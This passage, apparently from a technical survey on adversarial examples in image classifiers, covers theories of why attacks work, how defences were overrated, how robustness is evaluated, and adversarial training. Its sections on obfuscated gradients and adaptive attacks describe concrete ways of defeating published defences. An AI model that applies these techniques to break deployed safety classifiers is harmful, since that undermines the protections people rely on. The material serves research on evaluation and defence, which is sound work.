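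Photographs are much more concentrated than noise, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Suppose a class evenly fills a cube with sides half as long as those of the whole image space. That cube takes up only 1/2³⁰⁷² of the space, so *U* is 2³⁰⁷², and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18. An attack limited to 8/255 in L-infinity can change an image by at most 1.74 in L2. The theorem is correct, but under plausible assumptions about photographs it doesn't explain the attacks that people run.

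The theorem has two further conditions. First, the density must be finite, which it isn't if the images lie exactly on a lower-dimensional surface. Shafahi and colleagues suggest getting around this by adding a little noise to the data first. Second, the classifier must label every point in the cube. The theorem doesn't cover a classifier that can answer "don't know", although an attacker could still make it useless by pushing images into that category.

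High dimensionality does not by itself make a task harder to defend. Replacing each pixel of every MNIST digit with a block of four identical pixels doubles the L2 size of the images. Shafahi and colleagues proved that it also doubles the L2 change needed to fool every possible classifier, so the task is exactly as hard as before. Yet they found that ordinary classifiers trained on the enlarged digits were easier to fool, and attribute this to a weakness of the training.

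Shafahi and colleagues also compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of dimensions. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, even after adversarial training. They suspect that this is partly because photographs are more varied than digits, which lowers *U*. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because every task has some limit on robustness, but the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm. Nobody can calculate the limit for real photographs, because their exact distribution is unknown.

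*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) offers a different geometric explanation. If natural images lie on a lower-dimensional surface, a model can learn to separate the classes along that surface and still be wrong just off it, where an attacker has many directions to choose from. This may well apply to photographs, but it cannot be the only cause, since Gilmer and colleagues found adversarial examples on the spheres their data came from.

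### Useful patterns that people don't see

Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that mean nothing to a person. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many adversarial examples work by changing such patterns. On this view, the model has learned something true about the data, and it is vulnerable because the patterns it uses are easy to change.

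Their definitions treat a feature as a function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation remains positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

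A non-robust feature helps a model classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse the feature's correlation with the label. Ordinary training does not favor robust features, because it only measures how well a feature predicts the label.

To test whether models really use non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a model on images that seemed to have the wrong labels:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
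2. For each training image, they chose a target class and altered the image slightly until the classifier gave it that label. The L2 budget was 0.5, or about 2 steps out of 255 for each number if spread evenly.
3. They relabelled the altered image with the target class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these images alone.
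5. They tested the new classifier on ordinary, unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new classifier did far better on CIFAR-10 than the 10% expected by chance, which suggests that the alterations were not meaningless. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on a restricted version of ImageNet.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
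| Altered images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-target version is the more demanding test. If every training image of a dog is labeled "cat", a classifier that learns from the visible animal will call all real dogs cats. The new classifier scored 43.7%, so it often relied on the faint alterations instead, and these resembled something in real images of the target class.

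This may also explain transfer. Two models trained on similar data will probably learn some of the same non-robust features, so changing those features will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original classifier.

They then tried to remove non-robust features from the data. They rebuilt each training image to match the original only in the features used by an adversarially trained model. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave a classifier with some robustness. However, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and found that the removal was far from complete. They measured a robust accuracy of only 2.0% at a budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial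 training.

### Alternative readings of the experiment

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but independently reproduced the main result. The disagreement was about what that result means.

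The small alterations may carry faint traces of robust features, such as an animal's overall colour. With random target classes, the visible content of an image no longer predicts its label, so even a faint trace of the target class could help a new model. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* with a linear model that could use only ten robust features. The model reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-target images, so these traces explain at least part of the random-target result. After training on the fixed-target images, it reached only 6.8%, which is below chance. The fixed-target result is therefore much better evidence for non-robust features.

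Wallace (2019) showed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the altered images aren't necessary. He trained a model on unaltered images that all had wrong labels, taken from another model's mistakes, and it still classified ordinary test images with useful accuracy. A model's mistakes contain information about what it has learned. If it labels a horse on a green background as a frog, a second model can learn from that label that green backgrounds go with frogs. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this description in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, and argue that it supports their case, because the second model could not learn anything useful from the first one's mistakes unless the features behind them were useful.

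The most serious challenge came from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), which presented an attack designed to fool one network without fooling ten others trained separately on the same data. With a budget of 8/255, ordinary PGD fooled its target 99.6% of the time, and 52.1% of its examples also fooled a newly trained network. Nakkiran's attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of its examples also fooled the new network.

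He then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of example. In the table, the "shifted" label is the wrong label that each class had during training.

| Attack used to alter the training images | Test images given the correct label | Test images given the shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 2.5% | 75.9% |

A model trained on Nakkiran's examples learned only from the visible objects and their wrong labels, so his alterations contained no useful information about the target class. He calls such examples "bugs". Even when the examples were made with PGD, the new model predicted the shifted label more often than the correct one, unlike in the original experiment. How much a model relies on non-robust features evidently depends on the attack and its budget.

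Nakkiran also built a task in which bugs arise without any fragile pattern in the data. Each image is all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. A deep network that learned almost all the training labels, including the wrong ones, gave a different answer on nearly every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust when he stopped training before it had memorised the wrong labels.

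Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to rule out bugs. They claim that fixing every bug would still leave models vulnerable, because useful non-robust features would remain. The 2019 experiments support this more modest claim better than they support the paper's title.

It remains unclear what counts as a non-robust feature. Nakkiran considers the formal definition empty because every dataset has non-robust features under it. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that combining a useless, fragile pattern with a useful, robust one produces a feature that meets the definition. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge this gap but point out that such combinations could not produce the fixed-target result. The attack would reverse only the useless part, and the new model would learn to connect the useful part with the wrong label.

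Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many adversarial examples are bugs and how many change non-robust features. They showed each adversarial image to four other networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points. If the four networks' outputs hardly changed, they counted the image as a bug. Weak attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 models produced a sizeable share of bugs, while stronger attacks mostly changed non-robust features. Bugs seem to need smaller changes to the image, but PGD tends to find non-robust features once larger changes are allowed.

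The two kinds also respond differently to random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes like those used in training. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time, while examples designed not to transfer went back to the correct label 86% of the time. Crawford and colleagues warn that there is probably a continuum between the two. Their measure also assumes that networks of one design don't all share a flaw, since it would count such a flaw as a feature.

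### More features than dimensions

Superposition might explain what happens inside a network during an attack, which geometry and non-robust features do not. Each layer represents an image as a list of numbers, one per unit. Many interpretability researchers think that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. A layer with 20 units can have only 20 directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has units, so some directions must overlap, and activating one feature partly activates others. Researchers call this interference.

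Take a layer with two units that stores five features, as five arrows of length 1 spaced 72 degrees apart. If feature *i* has strength *a*ᵢ and direction *v*ᵢ, the network reads the strength of feature *j* as

$$a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

For neighbouring arrows, *v*ᵢ·*v*ⱼ is the cosine of 72 degrees, about 0.31. If only feature 2 is present, at strength 1, the network's reading for its neighbour, feature 1, is 0.31 instead of 0. The network can remove this false signal by subtracting 0.4 from every reading and replacing negative results with 0. This works well if features are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from most images. But if an attacker activates both neighbours of feature 1, its reading is 0.62, and 0.22 remains after the subtraction.

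In a wider layer the overlaps can be smaller, but there are more of them, so small changes to many learned features can add up, as small changes to many pixels do in the linear argument. Suppose feature 1 overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, and the network subtracts 0.2 from the total for feature 1. Any one of the 50 at full strength adds only 0.1, which the subtraction removes. An attacker who raises all 50 by just 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the network detects feature 1 at a strength of 0.3 although it is absent.

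Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in small artificial networks, following earlier work by Elhage and colleagues. Each network had to compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when they are sparser, so the experimenter can control superposition by varying sparsity. Across 30 networks, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

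Training the networks on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs reduced superposition at a given level of sparsity. In these small networks, then, changing either superposition or robustness changes the other.

For a real image classifier, they could test only one direction. They used versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet at different strengths. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so they used the errors of a sparse autoencoder as a proxy for superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features at a time, and it should make larger errors when there is more superposition. Its errors were smaller for the more robust versions of ResNet18. In the last stage, PGD examples also activated 2.8 times as many of the autoencoder's features as ordinary images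 did.

Both results are what we would expect if superposition makes networks vulnerable, but neither shows that it made ResNet18 vulnerable. Showing that would require reducing superposition in a real network and then measuring its robustness, and Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing so. Adversarial training could also make a network discard features for some other reason and reduce superposition as a side effect.

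*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses an artificial task in which the true label can be checked after every attack. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A network with fewer hidden dimensions than classes was vulnerable. PGD's changes closely matched the best possible attack calculated from the overlaps between classes, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. When the network had one dimension for each class, 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no adversarial examples.

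Stevinson and colleagues used the same task to give a precise account of transfer. They trained pairs of networks from different random starting points and varied how often the evidence for different classes appeared together. Correlations in the data limited how a network could arrange its features.

| Correlations in the training data | Arrangement of features across networks | Attacks that transfer |
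|---|---|---|
| None | Varies widely | 5% |
| Between pairs of inputs | Partly the same | 33% |
| Across all classes | Almost identical | 98% |

They also trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the output. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps in the output layer predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, but attacks could still succeed.

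Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but they don't claim it is necessary. The linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s suggests it isn't, since that classifier was just as easy to fool even though it had no hidden layer in which to store features.

### How the explanations fit together

The geometric results describe limits on every classifier, while non-robust features and superposition could explain why ordinary models fall well short of those limits, so all three explanations can be true. Nakkiran and Crawford and colleagues showed that bugs and non-robust features also coexist.

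*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network discard non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. Elimadi used the same small networks as Gorton and Lewis, but made 30 of the 100 input features strong and 70 weak, with the weak ones representing non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels.

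The result is clear, but the experiment's design made it likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attack could change an input by up to a tenth of the average size of the whole input. That limit was roughly 1, while a weak feature could never exceed 0.2, so an attacker could easily erase or imitate several weak features at once. The networks also had no labels to predict, so "non-robust" here means only "weak". The experiment shows that the proposed link is possible, but not that it occurs in image classifiers.

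The two explanations differ on the source of the fragility. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to the data, because a faint pattern that predicts "cat" is easy to change however a network stores it. Stevinson and colleagues attribute it to how the network stores features. The same feature could be fragile in one network but robust in another that stores it at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision. The experiment with seemingly mislabelled images cannot settle this, because its result could fit both explanations. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the alterations in those images activate interfering combinations of useful features, which would also let a new model learn from them.

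A decisive experiment would train image classifiers that learn the same features from the same data but store them with different amounts of overlap, or superposition. If less overlap made the classifiers much more robust, superposition would be a major cause of the weakness. If they stayed just as vulnerable, the features themselves would be the cause. Widening a network would not isolate the effect of overlap, because a wider network may also learn more features. Comparing ordinary models with adversarially trained ones has the same problem, since adversarial training may change both the features a network learns and the way it stores them. The opposite test would remove non-robust features from the data but keep the overlap, by using a network too narrow to store the remaining features separately. The rebuilt images available so far are not clean enough for that test.

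## How is robustness measured, and why were many defences overrated?

Researchers need a reliable measure of robustness to test any explanation of adversarial examples or any defence against them. For several years they published defences whose high scores fell sharply, often to zero, under more careful attacks.

### A failed attack proves little

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack can miss changes that would cause errors. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that a defender therefore has to show that no attack can succeed, while one successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness.

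Certificates, which prove that a label cannot change within the budget, give a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. The two bounds are occasionally close. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a classifier of handwritten digits whose developers had reported a robust accuracy of 96.38%. Stronger attacks lowered this to 93.96%, and certificates guaranteed 93.32%, so the true value lies between 93.32% and 93.96%. The gap is much wider for most large networks.

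Several attacks together give a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy than the best of them alone. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 images correctly, and two attacks each fool it on 400, with 250 in common. Each attack alone gives an upper bound of 60%. Together they fool the model on 550 images, which lowers the bound to 45%. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an image as a failure if any attack succeeds on it.

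### Hiding the gradient without removing the errors

Most strong attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can defeat them by making the gradient useless, even though the model may still fail on the same inputs.

A simple classifier might take a single number *x* between 0 and 1 as input. It computes the score *x* − 0.5 and outputs "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" otherwise. The input *x* = 0.52 is a cat, and the attacker may move it by up to 0.03. The score has a slope of 1, so the attacker knows that lowering *x* lowers the score. Lowering *x* to 0.49 makes the score −0.01, and the classifier wrongly outputs "dog".

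Now suppose the defender rounds the score to three decimal places. Almost every answer stays the same, but the graph of the score changes from a sloping line to a staircase with steps 0.001 wide. The slope is 0 on every step, so the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) leaves *x* at 0.52, and projected gradient descent (PGD) stays wherever it starts. About one random start in six would land among the errors, but this would be very rare for a photograph, which has many thousands of numbers.

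An attacker can recover the slope by comparing two points further apart. The rounded scores at 0.51 and 0.53 are 0.010 and 0.030, and dividing their difference by 0.02 gives a slope of 1 again. The points must be far enough apart to span several steps, since 0.5199 and 0.5201 both give 0.020. The attacker can also ignore the rounding when calculating the slope.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, use a similar case to explain why black-box attacks sometimes beat white-box ones. They also found a defence that did something like this by accident. It took the exponential of a number and then the logarithm of the result. This changes nothing mathematically, but it made the computed gradients unstable, and removing the step broke the defence.

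Very large scores can also hide the gradient. With two classes, the gradient of the usual loss is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label. If the correct label's score is 2 higher than the other's, *p* is 88% and 1 − *p* is 0.12. Multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't change which label the model picks, but it reduces 1 − *p* to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to 0 at ordinary computer precision. Croce and Hein found that the gradients of a published CIFAR-10 network were almost all zero. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD much more effective.

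### Nine defences in 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without proof. Seven of the defences relied on hidden gradients, which Athalye and colleagues call "obfuscated". New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, and the attacks could not reduce their accuracy below what their developers had claimed.

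One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Small changes to the value usually leave the code unchanged, so the model's output changes in steps, as it does with rounding. To attack it, Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the model's answer but substituted a smooth function to compute the gradient. Accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell from the reported 50% to 0%. A version that added adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% they measured for adversarial training alone. That version had been trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a strong one.

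Another defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so the gradient for one random choice was unreliable for the next. Its designers measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and considered an attack over more random choices computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random choices, the same method used to make the 3D-printed turtle, and reduced accuracy to 0%.

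A third defence, PixelDefend, used a generative model to clean up each image before classification. The cleaning took so many successive computations that the gradient either shrank towards zero or became extremely large. An attack that replaced the cleaning step with a simple approximation when computing the gradient lowered accuracy from 46% to 9%.

Hidden gradients often show up in a defence's own test results, because a weaker search does better than a stronger one. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

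- A one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- Random sampling finds errors that a gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Adversarial examples made on another model lowered the adversarially trained version's accuracy to 67%, while its designers' white-box attack lowered it only to 80%.

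### Thirteen more in 2020

Researchers responded by testing their defences against attacks designed specifically to break them. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences with such a test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then took thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. This shows that even a purpose-built attack can be far too weak, but it doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field, because they chose the defences for variety rather than at random.

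One of the thirteen, *k*-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), keeps only the *k* largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to 0. Tiny changes to the image alter which values survive, so the scores change abruptly and the gradient at one point is a poor predictor of how they change nearby. The designers reported 50.0% robust accuracy for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 random changes to the image and reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

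Other defences failed because their designers had given the attack the wrong goal. One detector rejected images whose scores shifted unusually when it added random noise. PGD's images were easy to catch because PGD pushes the model to be extremely confident in the wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its scores, averaged over the noise, matched those of a real image from another class. The detector caught none of these images, although its designers had reported a detection rate of 71.4%.

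Another defence was overrated despite a seemingly careful evaluation. It had a separate detector for each class and accepted a label only if that class's detector agreed. The designers tested it with an attack meant to raise the scores of the wrong classes' detectors, regardless of which label the classifier had chosen, so the attack used some of its budget on detectors that didn't matter. Aiming at one wrong class at a time reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

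In an adaptive attack, the tester designs the attack after the defence is complete, knowing how it works and limited only by the threat model. The tester looks for the part of the defence that makes ordinary attacks fail, then changes the attack's loss, gradient estimate or search to get around it. If the defender changes the defence, the tester has to start again. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this work, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences they studied.

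### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without tuning it. They noted that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines had produced poor evaluations. AutoAttack applies four attacks with fixed settings:

1. A version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It begins with steps of twice the budget and halves them when progress slows, restarting from the best point so far.
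2. The same search with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong labels.
4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that searches at random and uses up to 5,000 queries.

The loss in the second attack protects against the problem of very large scores. Its basic form is

$$-\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

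where *z*ᵧ is the score of the correct label, and *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1, with the correct label first, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying all three by 100 leaves it at −0.5.

The next table gives the robust accuracy of three CIFAR-10 models under each attack, at a budget of about 8/255.

| Model | Originally reported | PGD, usual loss | PGD, scale-free loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
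|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Network with very large scores | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| k-WTA | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

On the second model, PGD with the usual loss found almost no adversarial examples, while the other attacks worked. On k-WTA, FAB found none, and the gradient-free attack did best.

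Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models that always give the same answer for the same image. They measured lower accuracy under attack than originally reported for all but one model. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which the model's developers had obtained with an attack that needed far more computation. For most of the 49, the original figure was only somewhat too high. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a "minimal test" for new defences, and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

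*RobustBench* uses AutoAttack to compare defences at fixed budgets, which are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity on ImageNet. The leaderboard excludes models that have generally zero gradients, make random choices, or run an optimisation loop for each image. These designs often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and no standard test evaluates them reliably.

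The organisers also made AutoAttack warn that its result may be unreliable if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the white-box attacks. This warning appeared for k-WTA. The fixed test had shown that k-WTA was badly overrated, but its own figure of 18.5% accuracy was still too high. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered accuracy to 7.4%. The leaderboard therefore has a separate column for the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved.

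A fixed test may also lead designers to produce defences that work better against AutoAttack than against other attacks. Testing at a single budget gives little information about how a defence handles smaller or larger changes. *RobustBench* itself warns that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment.

### Measuring the whole curve

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, July 2026) plots accuracy against the perturbation budget ε instead of reporting it at a single budget. Its attacks search for the smallest change to each image that makes the model misclassify it, so one set of runs gives the accuracy at every budget.

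They built a pool of attacks for four norms: L2, L-infinity, L1 (which adds up the sizes of all the changes) and L0 (which counts how many numbers change). A procedure then repeatedly gave more computation to whichever attack improved the overall result most for the computation it used. This produced sets of attacks at three levels of effort, the largest using 12,000 passes through the network per image. They had 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. They used 17 to choose the attacks and held back 13 to test the choice.

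The next table compares the largest set with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models, at the standard budget for each norm. A positive difference means the new set gave a lower robust accuracy, which is the tighter bound.

| Norm | Models on which the new set matched or beat AutoAttack | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10 of 13 | +0.6 points |
| L2 | 13 of 13 | +1.5 points |
| L-infinity | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

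AutoAttack kept a slight lead in L-infinity, the most common setting. The small gap suggests that its L-infinity scores for ordinary adversarially trained models are close to what the best current gradient attacks can achieve. Over the whole curve, the new set matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models even in L-infinity, although Scionis and colleagues had to estimate AutoAttack's curve from ten budgets per model.

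The choice of budget and norm affected comparisons between models more than the choice of attack did. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. One model, trained only against L-infinity attacks, kept 66.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at the standard L-infinity budget but only 9.1% at the standard L1 budget.

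The new sets contain only white-box attacks that use gradients, so they can't faithfully test a defence that hides its gradients, such as k-WTA. AutoAttack is older but safer for testing such defences because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

### How much can be automated?

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, April 2026) proposes screening a model for hidden gradients before devoting computation to attacks. The software checks for three signals: unusually large gradients, gradients that change a lot under slight noise, and a large gap between white-box and black-box results. It flags the model if at least two are present. Talluri reports that it detected 92% of 12 setups with hidden gradients. However, Talluri set the threshold for the gradient-size signal to reach at least that rate on 12 such setups, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the software would work on new defences.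 The rounded classifier described earlier would not trigger the gradient-size signal, because its gradient is zero.

A second screening measure compares how far apart the classes are inside the network with how spread out each class is. It takes about a thirtieth as long as AutoAttack and ranked ten CIFAR-10 models in much the same order (rank correlation 0.82). This could help decide which models to test first, but Talluri warns that the measure may not carry over to other designs.

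The software also attacks each model under several norms and other kinds of change and reports the worst result. Across the ten models, that result averaged 23.5 points below the accuracy under L-infinity attacks alone. The drop depends partly on the budgets chosen for each type of attack, which have no common scale.

None of this automates the invention of an adaptive attack, but AI agents might. Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark that tested whether agents could break published defences. One agent succeeded on 75% of simplified exercises but only 13% of defences in their original research code, while another succeeded on 54% and 21%. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do.

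### What a robustness claim must state

Athalye and colleagues ask for claims specific enough for someone else to test. A trustworthy one states at least the following:

- The threat model, including whether the attacker knows the parameters and any random choices the defence makes. Athalye and colleagues would always let the attacker know the network's design and training method and send it queries.
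- The perturbation budget and its norm, preferably with results at several budgets.
- The attack effort: which attacks, how many steps and random starts, and whether anyone designed an attack for this particular defence. A defence that only makes each attack ten times slower is no more robust.
- The standard accuracy of the same model. A classifier that calls every image a cat never changes its answer under attack, but it is useless.
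- The standard and robust accuracy of an undefended baseline, meaning the same network with ordinary training. *RobustBench* ranks only defended models, as *VanillaBench* (2026) points out, so readers have to look for this elsewhere. If a method adds something to adversarial training, the comparison should also include adversarial training alone, which did better than the thermometer-encoded version.

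## How can a model be made robust, and what can be proved?

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences in 2018, and the two that held up both used adversarial training. It is still the usual way to make an image classifier robust, and the competitive entries on RobustBench depend on it. But the evidence that these classifiers are robust is only as good as the attacks researchers have tried. Other methods prove that changes to an input within a given limit cannot alter the prediction, though so far only for smaller changes or smaller networks.

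### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker can reach within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner problem by choosing δ, and the defender solves the outer one by choosing θ. Nobody can solve either exactly for a deep network, so adversarial training alternates between approximate solutions:

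1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and attack each image with projected gradient descent (PGD).
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using their original, correct labels.
4. Move the parameters a small step against the gradient of that loss.
5. Go on to the next batch. When an image comes up again, attack it afresh, because the parameters have changed.

Step 4 treats the attack as fixed, although changing the parameters also changes the best attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions by showing that the slope of the maximum loss with respect to θ equals the slope of the ordinary loss at the worst δ. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily.

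A linear classifier shows what this training changes. Suppose the *i*th number in an image averages *m*ᵢ for cats and −*m*ᵢ for dogs. With a weight of the right sign, it adds |*w*ᵢ|*m*ᵢ to the score of the correct class on average. An attacker who can change the number by up to ε can reduce that score by ε|*w*ᵢ|, so under attack the number helps on average only if *m*ᵢ is greater than ε. Ordinary training also uses numbers with smaller *m*ᵢ, because each adds a little accuracy. Adversarial training pushes their weights towards zero, and a network might discard its non-robust features in a similar way.

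The attack in step 2 has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on examples from the fast gradient sign method with a large budget, the networks learned to handle that narrow set of changes but were not robust to PGD. The network also has to be large enough. Some small networks that could learn to classify ordinary images gave every image the same label after training against PGD. The border between classes may need to be much more complicated to keep clear of a whole box of permitted changes around each image than to separate only the images themselves.

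The method worked well on handwritten digits. The best network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method worked much less well on the photographs in CIFAR-10, where accuracy under attack was 45.8%.

### Computing cost and robust overfitting

PGD needs a gradient for every step, so training against seven steps, as Mądry and colleagues did on CIFAR-10, takes about eight gradient computations per batch instead of the usual one. Researchers have tried to save time by reusing calculations or by attacking with a single step. Single-step training can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its resistance to stronger attacks.

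Training for longer can make a model less robust, even when the attack used in training is strong. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, measured robust accuracy on test images throughout training and found that it peaked early and then fell. They called this robust overfitting. The table shows accuracies under a PGD attack, calculated from their error rates.

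| Dataset and budget | Highest during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers), L-infinity 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy on adversarial versions of new images peaked just after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update. It then fell, while accuracy on adversarial versions of the training images kept rising. Ordinary deep learning seldom has this problem, and engineers usually train for as long as they can.

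The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the parameters from the point in training when the model did best on held-out images. TRADES, a widely used variant that balances the loss on ordinary and altered images, had reported a robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, which looked like a substantial advance. Rice and colleagues matched it with plain PGD training and early stopping. When they ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. They concluded that early stopping could match the gains of virtually all the recent algorithms. Their highest figures are slightly too high because they chose the stopping point using the test set, but that bias is far too small to explain drops of this size.

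Rice and colleagues also tried penalizing large weights, distorting the training images in several ways, and adding more images. Only adding images improved much on early stopping, and it did so only sometimes.

### Extra and synthetic images

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which is enough for high standard accuracy but perhaps too few for robust classification. Researchers first added real photographs from outside the dataset. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) instead added synthetic images from a diffusion model, which generates a picture by starting with noise and removing it step by step. This gave a robust accuracy of 60.6%, compared with 59.53% for earlier work that used extra real images.

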